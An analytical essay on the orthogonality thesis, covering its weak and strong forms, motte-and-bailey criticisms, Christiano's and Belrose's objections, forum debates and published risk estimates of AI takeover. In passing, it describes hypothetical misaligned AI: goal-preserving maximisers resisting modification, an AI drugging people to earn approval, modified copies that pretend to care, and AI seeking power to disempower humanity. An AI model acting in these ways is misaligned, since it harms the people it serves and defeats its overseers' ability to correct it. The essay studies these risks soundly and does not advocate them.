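We would also remember to eat, and we would do scientific research if it led to more paperclips later. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to answer the same two questions, and wanting the paperclips doesn't make the answers harder to find. So if a superintelligence could make a certain number of paperclips for pay, one that wanted paperclips could make at least as many.

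More generally, let *U* be any way of scoring outcomes. The strong form is that an agent trying to get a high *U* faces no difficulty in its thinking beyond working out which plans lead to a high *U*. Some goals are impossible even for someone paid to pursue them, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even. The article also excludes goals that specify the agent's reasons as well as the result, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

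The strong form isn't true by definition. It would be false if an agent could want paperclips only by lacking the intelligence to see how pointless they are, while a superintelligence paid to make them had no such limitation. It would also be false if every goal except kindness to sapient life were especially hard to keep or to pass on to a successor. Belrose's charge that the thesis is trivial is therefore hard to sustain, at least against the strong form.

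But the strong form is no more a forecast than the weak one. A taxi driver needs no more skill to reach a rubbish dump than to reach a railway station the same distance away, but that doesn't show how many passengers want to go to the dump. Similarly, the aliens test compares two agents that are both trying to make paperclips, and doesn't estimate how often anyone would build either of them.

The name "strong" can cause confusion because it suggests a bolder claim about the same thing, so readers who know the modest thesis may assume that the strong one is about probability. The wording can also mislead. Arbital refers to no extra difficulty in the "existence" of an agent with a given goal, but one forum reader quoted a version with "creating" instead, which sounds like a claim about engineering. The reader wondered whether it meant that no goals are more natural than others, or more likely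 to come out of a noisy process for making agents, and had never seen a good argument for that.

The strong form's claim about difficulty could support a claim about frequency, but only with the added premise that AI training favours short programs. Suppose that a program's length is roughly the length of the part that makes it intelligent plus the length of its goal. Training that favoured short programs would then favour short goals, which probably wouldn't be human ones. The strong form doesn't address whether training favours short programs.

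Yudkowsky put the idea more briefly in a 2023 tweet that Belrose disputed. As a commenter on *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* quotes it, if a superintelligence can calculate which actions would produce a galaxy full of paperclips, then "you can just as easily have" one that carries them out. Yudkowsky's "easily" compares a machine that works out a plan with one that also acts on it, whereas Bostrom's "could easily" was about the goals the first superintelligence might have. The commenter was confused by the tweet at first, but decided that it was obviously correct, and useful, if the calculation covered every detail.

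Another commenter defended Yudkowsky against an accusation of "rewriting history", saying that the tweets fitted what he had written a decade before. The definition in the tweet is essentially the one in the Arbital article, which describes early 2017 as the present. So Yudkowsky did not invent this modest definition in 2023 to escape criticism, which would have been the retreat a motte-and-bailey requires.

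### Christiano's doubts

Arbital has better arguments for the strong form than the size of the space of minds. One is that an agent would try to keep its goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and can predict what he would do after taking it. For the same reason, a paperclip maximiser would avoid changing itself into something that makes fewer paperclips.

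Another argument is that researchers can mathematically describe agents that will pursue any goal they are given. The most recent ones the article mentions could even reason about and modify themselves without losing the goal. However, they are hopelessly slow, because the time they need is roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they consider. Yudkowsky answers that anyone who thinks all AIs will come to value sapient life has to explain why researchers could speed up agents that value it but not agents that pursue paperclips.

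In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was surprised that people, including Yudkowsky, were 99% confident in the thesis. Yudkowsky suggested making it precise by counting it as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as efficient in its thinking as any other agent with the same resources, and about as advanced in its technology. Christiano thought 99% confidence was much too high even if the required efficiency were only 50%, though he would then go as far as calling the thesis "very likely".

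He considered several ways the strong form could fail. A powerful AI might contain many internal processes, some of which become good at spreading themselves instead of serving the AI's overall goal. Controlling them would take effort, and an AI that didn't much care what it ended up wanting could spend less. Alternatively, a goal might have to shape a system's behaviour at every level, in which case a complicated goal would require more memory and communication than a simple one.

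Christiano didn't think a small handicap would matter much. He imagined two projects racing to take over the world, whose productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of about two. A project that was 5% less productive than its rival would still have about a 48% chance of winning. He called a loss of this size "regrettable but far from catastrophic".

His most important point for the argument about risk is that most plausible failures of the thesis would be bad news. If some goals were ruled out for an AI, he thought human values were much more likely to be among them than paperclips. Human values are complicated, so if complicated goals make an AI harder to build, a kind AI is harder to build. Refuting the strong form would make AI safer only if the difficult goals were the dangerous ones, which people who attack it sometimes overlook.

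### Do trained systems refute it?

Belrose considers the strong form "pretty obviously false", again because suitable training data is scarcer for some goals than for others. She thinks Yudkowsky ignores this because he still pictures AI as a brain in a box in someone's basement. She cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in a debate with Yudkowsky years earlier that the key component of intelligence is "content", meaning a lot of specific knowledge.

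The aliens test shows the flaw in this objection. If there were hardly any data on making paperclips, an AI that wanted paperclips would be bad at making them, but so would an AI that made them for pay, because both need the same knowledge. The strong form allows for scarce data making a goal harder to achieve. Belrose has a point about how a developer gets the AI to want paperclips in the first place, because data matters a great deal there. Anyone who cites the strong form as evidence about what training will produce is misusing it.

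Beren Millidge's *orthogonality is expensive* raises a different problem. Millidge takes the thesis to mean that goals and core intelligence separate cleanly, and argues that such a separation has serious drawbacks. The reader who objected that this wasn't the thesis they knew was distinguishing "for every goal, there is a possible AI that pursues it" from the much stronger claim that "there is an AI that could be given any goal". Similarly, every lock may have a key that opens it even if no single key opens them all.

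Bostrom and Yudkowsky both assert the weaker claim. Yudkowsky treats something like the stronger one separately, in the draft notes to the Arbital article, under the name "value loadability". This is the claim that there is at least one practical method of building advanced AI that leaves its makers free to choose the goal. Millidge's argument is a reason to doubt that such a method would be efficient, which matters for safety because a developer who wants to install a good goal would want an efficient way to do it. The argument doesn't refute the strong form, because a paperclip maximiser with its goal built into every part of its thinking would not have to devote resources to being able to pursue other goals.

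The discussion of *Beliefs are Chosen to Serve Goals* contains a similar misunderstanding. One side argued that some goals don't fit into a very simple model of the world, and that this "kills the orthogonality thesis stone-dead". The other side replied that the strong form already takes the complexity of the goal into account.

### The exchange of April and May 2026

The longest recent argument about this followed *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, published on 30 April 2026. Its author, who writes as lumpenspace, accepts logical orthogonality but rejects empirical orthogonality. He or she says the paperclip maximiser fairly illustrates that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, but also "quietly smuggles in" the assumption that a silly goal would survive once the machine could reflect on it and change itself.

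One critic asked who had ever said this and quoted Arbital's statement that the thesis is only about the space of possible designs. Someone else replied that the quotation covered only the weak form, while lumpenspace was attacking the strong one.

The critic replied that both forms are about someone who understands intelligence deeply and builds a mind from scratch. They have nothing to do with competition, or with growing minds or searching for them among competing programs. Neither form implies that all goals are equally likely to arise, a claim the critic called "trivially false". The critic also wasn't sure that the strong form was true. One of their favourite awkward cases was an agent that has to fill the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is a prime number. That goal can be stated briefly, but building a working mind around it might be much harder.

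The critic was right about the definitions. "Strong orthogonality" in the post's title is not Arbital's strong form, and another commenter advised lumpenspace to use "empirical orthogonality" throughout. But some people may still hold the view the post attacks. In one of Cooper's polls, which also came up in the exchange, 14 of 16 people said that the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. This is weak evidence, because in Cooper's other poll, with differently worded options, 10 of 13 chose an answer about what is theoretically possible.

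One of the post's arguments does bear on Arbital's strong form, although the critic didn't take it up. The post argues that a machine would have to use computing power to translate "paperclip" into its changing picture of physics. If keeping a goal, and not just achieving it, takes extra computing power, that counts against the strong form. Arbital lists "selection filters" among the possible objections to the thesis, but has only a note to write the answer later.

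How serious this problem is depends on how hard it is to translate a goal into a new understanding of the world, and on which goals need translating. A commenter observed that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics. Another replied that people who stop believing in God often do change their values. "Human" and "happiness" are everyday concepts too, like "paperclip", so a kind AI would face the same translation problem. Several defenders of the orthodox view said this difficulty was a large part of why they expected alignment to be hard. As with Christiano's examples, the objection may be correct without being a reason to worry less about AI.

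Lumpenspace also blurred "possible" and "likely". The post opens by disputing that a self-improving AI "should be expected" to keep a silly goal, but according to a later note, its target is the view that a superintelligence *can* have such a goal while competing for control of the universe. A commenter asked which view the post was disputing. Elsewhere in the discussion, someone suspected that lumpenspace's side had a motte of its own, because its arguments about what will survive competition seemed to rest on an undefended belief that a superintelligence with no human values might still be good.

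Lumpenspace eventually named the target as the claim that there is a "significant risk" of a superintelligence pursuing a valueless goal, and said they would be grateful if nobody had ever claimed this. One defender of orthodoxy immediately replied that they did claim it, but that it was better kept separate from the orthogonality thesis because the chance of misalignment depends on "a stack of additional arguments". The defender stood by the bold claim and denied that the orthogonality thesis was enough to support it, which is the opposite of the retreat in a motte-and-bailey.

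A commenter more sympathetic to the post said that most conversations didn't go this way. In this commenter's account, when someone suggests that an AI would develop complex and interesting goals instead of something random like paperclips, people often answer "but orthogonality thesis!", as if that settled which goals the AI would have. The commenter's opponent found this plausible but hadn't seen it happen, and suggested collecting one or two real examples to show people next time.

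## Do popular presentations turn the thesis into a forecast?

In a note added to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* after publication, Cooper listed three prominent sources that seemed to present the thesis as the independence claim: a paper on emergency food supplies, a popular book by the philosopher Will MacAskill, and a forum comment by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. All three go beyond Bostrom's definition, but none bases a forecast of disaster on the thesis alone.

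### "Essentially arbitrary" goals

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, compare spending on AI safety research with spending on resilient foods as ways to protect humanity's long-term future. Resilient foods are those, such as mushrooms, that people could still produce if a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption blocked the sunlight. To explain why AI might be dangerous, they write that "the goals of the intelligence are essentially arbitrary", and cite Bostrom's 2012 paper.

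Armstrong uses almost the same words in the abstract of his paper, where he argues that superintelligent agents "with essentially arbitrary goals can exist". Leaving out "can exist" turns a claim about possible machines into a description of the one that people will build. The word "arbitrary" is also ambiguous. In mathematics, "let *n* be an arbitrary whole number" means that *n* can be any whole number, but in everyday speech an arbitrary choice is one made for no good reason. The sentence is a loose paraphrase of Bostrom if "arbitrary" has its mathematical meaning, but with the everyday meaning it implies that developers' intentions make no difference.

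The sentence concludes only that there is "a potentially serious risk", and Denkenberger and colleagues base the paper's figures for that risk on the views of researchers who study existential risk, not on the proportion of possible goals that are bad. They estimate the risk in two ways. Multiplying the total risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century (16% on average) by the share of it due to AI (26%) gives about 4%, while a direct estimate averages 8%. They give the first method twice as much weight, so the combined figure is a little over 5%.

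Cooper feared that people who misread the thesis would neglect other causes, but in this paper Denkenberger and colleagues argue for another cause, resilient foods. Within their models, they are 98% to 99% confident that extra money does more good now there than in AI safety. Exaggerating the danger of AI would have weakened their case.

### MacAskill's "almost certainly"

In chapter 4 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill describes the scenario people most associate with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a single AI improves itself until it is far more capable than all of humanity. He adds: "Almost certainly, its aims would not be the same as humanity's aims." Cooper could not remember whether Bostrom had claimed this. Bostrom did not claim it in the central argument of his book, where he wrote "could easily" instead.

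The sentence is also hard to reconcile with MacAskill's own forecast. In an endnote quoted by *My take on What We Owe the Future*, a critical review, he puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at "around 3 percent". The reviewer infers from the same endnote that MacAskill sees about a 33% chance of AI powerful enough to transform the economy by 2100. So even if such AI arrives, he seems to put the chance of a takeover at only about one in eleven.

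One explanation is that "not the same as humanity's aims" is a very easy condition to meet. Humanity has no single set of aims, and even an AI that wanted only to follow instructions would meet the condition. MacAskill also calls it an open question how good or bad a civilisation run by AI agents would be, so he does not treat different aims as necessarily terrible. Nor does he present the single self-improving AI as the only possibility, since in a passage that Robin Hanson excerpts in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he also mentions newer work in which progress is slower or many AIs take over together.

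Cooper still has a point, because "almost certainly" is in the main text and the 3% is in an endnote on page 274. But *My take on What We Owe the Future* raises the opposite complaint, that MacAskill makes an AI takeover look too unlikely. The reviewer worried that newcomers would feel "bait-and-switched" when they joined the effective altruism movement and found that most people there considered AI the biggest long-term priority.

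The reviewer puts the chance of a takeover this century at 35%, and the working shows how much of such a forecast can depend on counting possible goals. It multiplies six probabilities, using a breakdown by Joe Carlsmith:

- Dangerously capable AI that can plan is feasible by 2100: 80%.
- There are strong incentives to build it: 85%.
- Building a version that doesn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that does but looks attractive: 75%.
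- Some of these systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage: 90%.
- They permanently disempower humanity: 80%.
- This destroys most of the future's value: 95%.

The step given 75% is the closest to the dispute about goals, and the reviewer supports it with engineering reasons, arguing that controlling something much more capable than oneself seems very hard and that existing technical methods offer little hope. The reviewer uses a counting argument only in the last step, writing that there is "a large possible space of values" and that pursuing most of them would leave a nearly worthless future. Someone who rejected that argument and cut the last step's probability from 95% to 50% would still get a total of about 18%.

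### Miles's video and his comment

Miles made his video on the orthogonality thesis for viewers who had objected to an earlier video about a superintelligent machine that cares only about collecting stamps. Some of them thought such a machine would be stupid, because anything really intelligent would have complex goals or choose its own. The possibility claim is the right reply, since they believed that intelligence rules out a simple goal.

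In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Cooper complains that Miles calls it a "mistake" to believe in a relationship between intelligence and goals without specifying what kind of relationship he means. Cooper says Miles corrects the mistake by pointing to the is-ought problem, David Hume's claim that facts about how the world is do not by themselves imply what anyone ought to do. If Hume was right, which some philosophers dispute, that is a good reply to someone who thinks intelligence logically guarantees good goals. It does not work against someone who thinks the two usually go together. For example, learning that smoking causes cancer does not logically commit anyone to quitting, but it could still make people much more likely to quit.

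Miles's comment is explicitly about likelihood. He asks why anyone should expect to hit a tiny target without a specific reason, the same question that came up in the exchange over Belrose's accusation. Cooper treats this as what Miles thinks the thesis means. It seems closer to a counting argument, because Miles compares the size of the target with the size of the space and doesn't mention whether intelligence and goals are correlated. His question also allows for an answer, since the way developers train AI might be the specific reason he asks for.

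### What introductions tell newcomers

Some introductions say outright that the thesis is not a forecast. *What is the orthogonality thesis?*, a page on the AI safety question-and-answer site AISafety.info, says that the thesis by itself "only states that unaligned superintelligence is possible, not that it is likely". A footnote adds that people commonly misread the thesis as implying that a real design process is equally likely to produce any set of goals.

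The page's description of Yudkowsky's strong form is less careful, because it uses the misleading word "creating". The footnote makes this less misleading by adding that even the strong form is not a prediction about which systems people will try to build, but readers who skip the footnote will miss that.

The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry gives two definitions in two sentences without distinguishing them. The first, that intelligence and motivation are "not mutually interdependent", is close to the independence claim. The second is the possibility claim, that an agent "could in principle" combine any level of ability with any goals. LessWrong's wiki instead has the Arbital article, which begins with a claim about which agents "can exist".

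The language of independence did not originate with wiki editors. Armstrong opens his abstract by describing Bostrom's thesis as the idea that the goals and intelligence of artificial agents "are independent of each other". Bostrom is more careful in his own abstract, where he limits the thesis to "possible artificial intellects" and says it holds "with some caveats".

In a script posted on LessWrong, a video maker called michael lethal ai imagines a viewer asking why something so clever would want something so stupid that it leads to death for its creator. The reply is that the viewer is "missing the basics of the orthogonality thesis", because any goal can go with any level of intelligence. This is a fair answer if the viewer thinks a clever machine couldn't want such a thing. But the viewer may instead be asking what would give the machine that goal, which the thesis doesn't explain. A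 commenter in the 2026 debate complained about a very similar reply, "but orthogonality thesis!"

Presentations that make bolder forecasts often base them on reasons other than the orthogonality thesis. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, an article on the blog Cold Takes, predicts that powerful AI will "likely" end up with unintended aims, because rewarding and punishing a system by trial and error is an unreliable way to give it the intended ones. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* attributes a stronger claim to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, that developers will "almost certainly fail" to give AI drives that remain aligned.

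Their reasons are also about training. Developers can't directly give an AI a desire to be helpful, so they reward outward signs of helpfulness, such as people expressing approval. An AI that gained more power than it had in training might discover that it could get more of those signs by drugging people. Or training might leave it with some strange preference, best satisfied by something as different from human flourishing as the sweetener sucralose is from sugar. These examples don't establish "almost certainly", but a critic has to answer them by looking at how training works, not by pointing out that possible things are often unlikely.

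### The evidence on what readers believe

Cooper tried to find out how many people hold the strong reading, but it is difficult to ask people about this confusion without clearing it up for them. In one of the polls in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, 14 of 16 people chose little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. Someone then pointed out that respondents might have taken "no relationship" to mean that neither strictly implies the other, which is the modest reading.

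The reworded poll, in which 10 of 13 people chose theoretical possibility, had a different flaw. Someone commented early on that the claim of no statistical relationship was "clearly false", which probably put people off choosing it.

The polls were tiny, but chance alone doesn't easily explain why they disagree. If both were random samples, the first would suggest that about 60% to 98% of people hold the strong reading, and the second that at most about 55% do. The wording or the comment probably changed the answers. Cooper's best guess is that 20% to 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis think it states the independence claim. That range covers most of the gap between the two polls, so the polls did little to narrow the estimate.

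Even a perfect poll of this kind would measure only what people think a term means. Someone could misdefine the orthogonality thesis and still have good reasons to expect dangerous AI. In the comments, Steven Byrnes suspected that people would answer differently about "intelligence" in the abstract than about the intelligent programs that future developers will actually write. A more useful survey would ask about both, and about why people expect AI to have bad goals.

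The comments also provide some evidence. Besides the reader who had thought the thesis was the main reason for researchers' concern, one who had talked to Cooper before publication said they had never considered the difference between "no known law" and "near-0 statistical correlation". This reader would probably have chosen the former if asked, but the latter had been "rattling around" because the name suggested orthogonal vectors. Another had first taken Bostrom's book to mean that a random AI is probably not aligned. A fourth wanted to estimate the size of the space of possible goals, imagine an AI starting at a random point in it, and adjust that baseline in light of other evidence. These readers chose to comment on a post about the confusion, so their comments can show that it exists but not how common it is.

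### Experts and everyone else

Byrnes thought Cooper was overstating the problem. He agreed that "orthogonality, therefore alignment is hard" is a bad argument and that somebody must have made it, but he doubted that it was popular among experts. Cooper replied that the post made no claims about experts, and that it would be moderately surprising if more than a small minority of them paid the thesis any attention. Cooper was concerned about the non-experts who make up most of the effective altruism community, because they decide where to donate, which careers to pursue and sometimes which grants to make, and they shape the advice that newcomers receive.

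Byrnes wasn't convinced, because he couldn't see where non-experts would have picked up the idea. He was the reader who had never seen anyone rest the case for AI safety on the thesis alone, and he supported this by listing what well-known writers and speakers use instead of it or alongside it:

- Brian Christian, Stuart Russell and Bostrom discuss instrumental convergence, Goodhart's law (a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target), or both.
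- Sam Harris talks about arms races and about how easily a small error in specifying human values could ruin the result.
- Ajeya Cotra discusses inner misalignment, in which a system learns goals other than the ones its training rewards.
- Miles discusses all of the topics above.
- Toby Ord uses the "second species" argument, that humans control their own future because of their mental abilities and might lose that control to something smarter.

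The list is good evidence that popular presentations don't rely on the thesis alone. But only some of the items, such as Goodhart's law and inner misalignment, add what the thesis lacks, which is a reason to expect AI to end up with goals that nobody intended. The second species argument is about power. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* makes the same comparison with chimpanzees and blackbirds, which don't control their own fate. The comparison shows why a superintelligence's goals would matter a great deal, but not what they would be.

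Instrumental convergence also cannot show by itself which goals AI will have, because it describes how an AI with a given goal would tend to behave. One commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accepted Cooper's point about the orthogonality thesis alone, but wrote that the thesis and instrumental convergence together do make a case that AI is unaligned by default. Another thought the combination was enough for the argument, though they added inner misalignment to make it more complete. So Byrnes may be right that hardly anyone argues from orthogonality alone, but some readers argue from these two premises, which together still do not show which goals AI will have.

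### Can a community be guilty?

Byrnes and Cooper could both be right if researchers defend the modest claim while many newcomers believe a bold one. Whether this counts as a motte-and-bailey by the community depends on how the two groups are connected.

Suppose a drug company's sales staff tell doctors that a pill cures migraines, while its lawyers tell regulators only that it helps some patients. It is reasonable to accuse the company of evasion, even though no employee has changed position, because the same managers direct both departments and profit from the difference. The AI safety community has no such managers, so a critic who accuses it of evasion would need other evidence that people are using the modest claim to protect the bold one.

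Citations can create that kind of protection. When Denkenberger and colleagues cite Bostrom for a strong claim, they give it the authority of a paper in which he mostly defends a weaker one. A sceptic who looks up the reference will find a careful argument and may conclude that it supports the strong claim. This can happen without anyone intending to mislead or retreating to the weaker claim.

The motte-and-bailey accusation would be much stronger if people who defend the modest claim let the bold one pass because it helps their side. But Byrnes called the inference wrong, and AISafety.info warns against the misreading. Another commenter had the impression that they had heard Cooper's point many times before, and thought that public materials often fail to reflect the discussion among people in the field. That would be a failure to communicate, apparently a persistent one, rather than a shared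 habit of evasion. Cooper found it worrying that the community had used the term for ten years without separating two nearly opposite meanings.

The people whose conversations prompted Cooper's post came closer to a motte-and-bailey than any of the published sources the post lists. When the likelihood claim was doubted, they answered with Bostrom's two axes, which support only the possibility claim. Anyone who then went back to treating the large risk as established would have completed the motte-and-bailey. However, Cooper only summarises these conversations, and the speakers may have had other reasons that they would have given if pressed.

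### Blame for a predictable misreading

Cooper was "not accusing anyone of wrongdoing" and wanted only to explain how the stronger readings had spread. Still, writers bear some responsibility for misunderstandings they could have foreseen and easily prevented, especially if readers may act on them. Readers also bear some responsibility and should look up a technical term before choosing a career because of it, though this is less helpful when a wiki entry gives two definitions.

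By this standard, Bostrom's 2012 paper does fairly well. He wrote it for an academic journal, defined his terms, and included a footnote about what the thesis does not imply. He is more at fault in the 2014 book, which reached a much wider audience without that footnote. MacAskill was also writing for general readers, and could have avoided the problem by replacing "almost certainly" with something closer to his own estimate or by moving the 3% into the main text.

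People who introduce the thesis today have less excuse than Bostrom did for not warning against the misreading. It is now well documented, and *What is the orthogonality thesis?* warns against it in one sentence.

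## What work does the possibility claim do by itself?

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis often answer the motte-and-bailey charge by saying that the modest claim is useful by itself. They use it to rebut the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine must be good. If that belief were true, nobody would need to worry about giving a superintelligence decent goals, because it would find them by itself. They don't offer the claim as proof that AI will probably have bad goals.

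If this is right, the possibility claim is useful by itself, unlike the stone tower in Shackel's metaphor, which people would keep only to protect the land around it. But how useful it is depends on whether anyone really believes that intelligence guarantees goodness, and on how much giving up that belief should change their estimate of the risk.

### The young Yudkowsky

The LessWrong user tailcalled disputed Belrose's view that the orthogonality thesis is trivial in a short post. Without the thesis, tailcalled argued, someone might try to improve the world by rushing to build AGI, expecting it to work out the meaning of life and then achieve it. Yudkowsky once held this view himself, and according to tailcalled, the reasoning behind the thesis helped change his mind.

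Yudkowsky (1999), in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". In a later essay, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he reconstructs with some embarrassment the argument he remembers making in 1997. It goes roughly like this:

1. If life has no meaning, all outcomes are equally good, so this possibility gives no reason to prefer one action to another.
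2. We should therefore act as though life has a meaning, even though we don't know what it is.
3. Humans are still arguing about the answer, so we need a superintelligence to find it.
4. Someone who objects that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity must think either that this would be the right thing to do or that nothing is right. In the second case, building a superintelligence can't be wrong.

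In symbols, let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and let *D* be how much better it is to build the superintelligence than not to, if life has one. The expected advantage of building it is

*p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pD*.

This is positive for any *p* above zero, as long as *D* is positive. The argument takes for granted that *D* is positive, because it assumes that a machine that discovered the right thing to do would do it. Yudkowsky now says he hadn't noticed he was making this assumption. He had thought of "should" as a kind of essence that would bind any mind that worked it out.

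The possibility claim breaks the argument at this point. If a superintelligence could know what is right and do something else, life could have a meaning and the machine could act against it, so *D* might be negative. The claim doesn't show that *D* is negative, since that depends on how likely the machine is to behave badly and how much harm it would do.

The mistake affected what Yudkowsky recommended. In February 1999, in a mailing list thread titled "Posthuman mind control", he and Bostrom argued about whether to give future minds any particular values. Bostrom thought that a being with a fundamental value would not want to change it. Yudkowsky answered that posthumans would "find their own goals" whatever goals they started with, and he asked Bostrom to agree not to add "any safeguards against changing the goals". In January he had written that if it came down to "Us or Them", he was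 with the superintelligences.

Bostrom proposed giving machines respect for human rights as a fundamental value from the start. If an objective morality existed, they could still discover it and revise their values once they were intelligent enough to know what they were doing. The precaution would do little harm if intelligence leads to goodness, and could matter enormously if it doesn't. Anyone who doubts that intelligence guarantees goodness has a reason to take this precaution, so the possibility claim has a practical use here without any estimate of how likely bad goals are.

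Yudkowsky then argued that an AI didn't need initial goals, even if morality was subjective, and that superintelligences probably wouldn't have goal systems. Bostrom replied that intelligent behaviour is purposeful, so an agent can't behave intelligently without goals. He gave the example of a shrewd military commander who feels no emotion but knows he wants to defeat the enemy.

In December 2004, Yudkowsky told another mailing list that he had been "mistaken" about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He partly blamed people who had kept telling him when he was younger that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and that arguing against it had led him to make the opposite mistake about AI. So he accepted the possibility claim for machines while rejecting the independence claim for humans.

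His case shows that someone who thought hard about AI could deny the possibility claim and draw a dangerous conclusion, but not that accepting the claim was the only way to avoid that conclusion. A commenter on tailcalled's post thought there were several other ways to reject the argument. One could, for instance, doubt that life has a single meaning that is the same for every mind.

The same commenter noted that the thesis could even encourage someone to rush to build AGI. If an AGI can have any goal, they "just" have to build one that will improve the world, and the thesis doesn't imply that this is hard.

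Another commenter said that the thesis defeats only an extreme version of letting the AI work out morality, and that developers could instead train it to reason about morality, as they do in constitutional AI, a method that uses a written set of principles. Tailcalled doubted that this would be safe for a superintelligence, because humans who reason freely about morality arrive at alarming ideas, such as filling the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. That may be a good objection, but it concerns a particular training method and doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis.

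### Does anyone still deny it?

Yudkowsky gave up his early view more than twenty years ago, and some critics think no sensible person holds it now. One reader of *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* called the idea that AGI could not possibly be misaligned "clearly a crazy view". The reader couldn't see why Yudkowsky had put the thesis to Caplan, who readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

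Someone else answered that many smart people expect intelligent machines to be benevolent until they look at the arguments. On LessWrong, another commenter recalled talking to about a dozen people who asked whether such a clever machine wouldn't understand what we meant, or realise that killing humans was wrong. These anecdotes show that the question comes up a lot, but not that the people asking it think intelligence guarantees goodness. They may only think it makes goodness likely.

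The blogger Bentham's Bulldog has a more considered view, and gives the thesis, as Bostrom defines it, a credence of about 50%. The blogger argues that if there are objective facts about what is worth pursuing, something far cleverer than any human would discover them and, if it were fully rational, act on them. We can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser, but we can also imagine a mind that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it thinks is false. Nobody expects a superintelligence to make that mistake, so the blogger sees no reason to expect it to be mistaken about morality.

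A commenter objected that reasoning may not lead everyone to the same conclusions. They pictured all possible beliefs as a spider's web with many clusters, each a consistent and defensible set of views. In this picture, reasoning moves a thinker towards a nearby cluster, but nothing marks the true one, and from most starting points a thinker might never reach it. The blogger replied that reasoning not only makes beliefs consistent but also lets us grasp deep truths we didn't start with, though neither had a way to settle the disagreement.

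Part of the blogger's confidence comes from a mistake like the young Yudkowsky's. The blogger is 85% sure that moral realism is true, and adds that if it is false, nothing matters, so perhaps we should ignore that case. The blogger gives this "wager" a 50% chance of being sound, so halves the remaining 15% and concludes that moral realism has a 92.5% chance of being true. But a reason to ignore a possibility when making decisions doesn't make it less probable. Even if the wager is sound, the chance that moral realism is false is still 15%, and in that case a paperclip maximiser would have no moral facts to discover.

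Bentham's Bulldog is also less firm about the possibility claim than the 50% suggests. The blogger considers the objection that a superintelligence might get better only at achieving its goals, not at choosing them, and answers that this is possible but "not the most likely scenario". Since Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at achieving goals, the blogger has conceded most of his thesis. Some of the blogger's arguments are therefore against the likelihood claim.

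In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects the orthogonality thesis "in its practically-relevant version" and says that at most he believes in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". But he accepts that a superintelligence could master human moral philosophy and never use it to question its paperclip goal: "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial."

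He is really disputing the independence claim. He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and has helped to end slavery and emancipate women. He calls the Second World War a "civilization-scale test" of the thesis, and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted smarter and more thoughtful people. One war is weak evidence for a general law, but a tendency for knowledge to improve people's goals is at least relevant evidence against the independence claim.

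A tendency for more intelligent people to behave better might not extend to machines. When a LessWrong reader pointed out that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes, another answered that bigger rockets also tend to blow up less often than small ones, but nobody should trust a rocket a hundred times bigger than a Saturn V to be safe. The first reader replied that bigger rockets are safer because their makers spend more on testing them, whereas nobody tests clever brains more thoroughly, so the human pattern still needs an explanation. It does, but if clever people commit fewer crimes mainly because they have better legal ways to get what they want, the pattern may not hold for a machine that no police force can stop.

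A researcher whom LessWrong readers questioned about AI risk denied that smart paperclip maximisers could exist. He argued that such a machine would realise that a different design might make more paperclips. To find out, it would have to create modified versions of itself, but these might stop caring about paperclips and only pretend to care. If it refused to take that risk, faster-evolving rivals would defeat it. At most, this argument shows that a paperclip maximiser would lose to its rivals, not that one couldn't exist.

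### What moral realism would have to show

Philosophers have a more rigorous argument that a superintelligence must be good, which Leonard Dung examines in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (*Analysis*, 2024). The argument relies on Häggström's three conditions: that objective moral truths exist, that a superintelligence could know them, and that knowing them would move it to act. Dung states the third condition as a strong form of moral internalism, under which anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.

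Both views have many supporters among specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is). In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of these specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism. If the same people answered both questions, between 7% and 41% of them favour both views. If the two views were unrelated, the figure would be about 27%, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

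Even specialists who favour both views needn't conclude that a superintelligence would be good. Many internalists think only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Many also think that other motives can outweigh the moral one.

Dung argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even from the strong form. He considers the amoralist, who might be a professor of moral philosophy and give excellent ethical advice, but who feels no motivation to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist. They deny only that the professor is making real moral judgements, perhaps because someone who isn't moved by the word "ought" isn't using it with its full meaning.

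The same goes for a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that the machine is insincere but doesn't rule it out, which Dung calls "not comforting."

This reply works because internalism, as Dung understands it, is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. An opponent could answer that a superintelligence must be able to make genuine moral judgements, since otherwise there would be something it couldn't understand. But the opponent would then have to show that no machine could be superb at planning without this ability, which Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't require.

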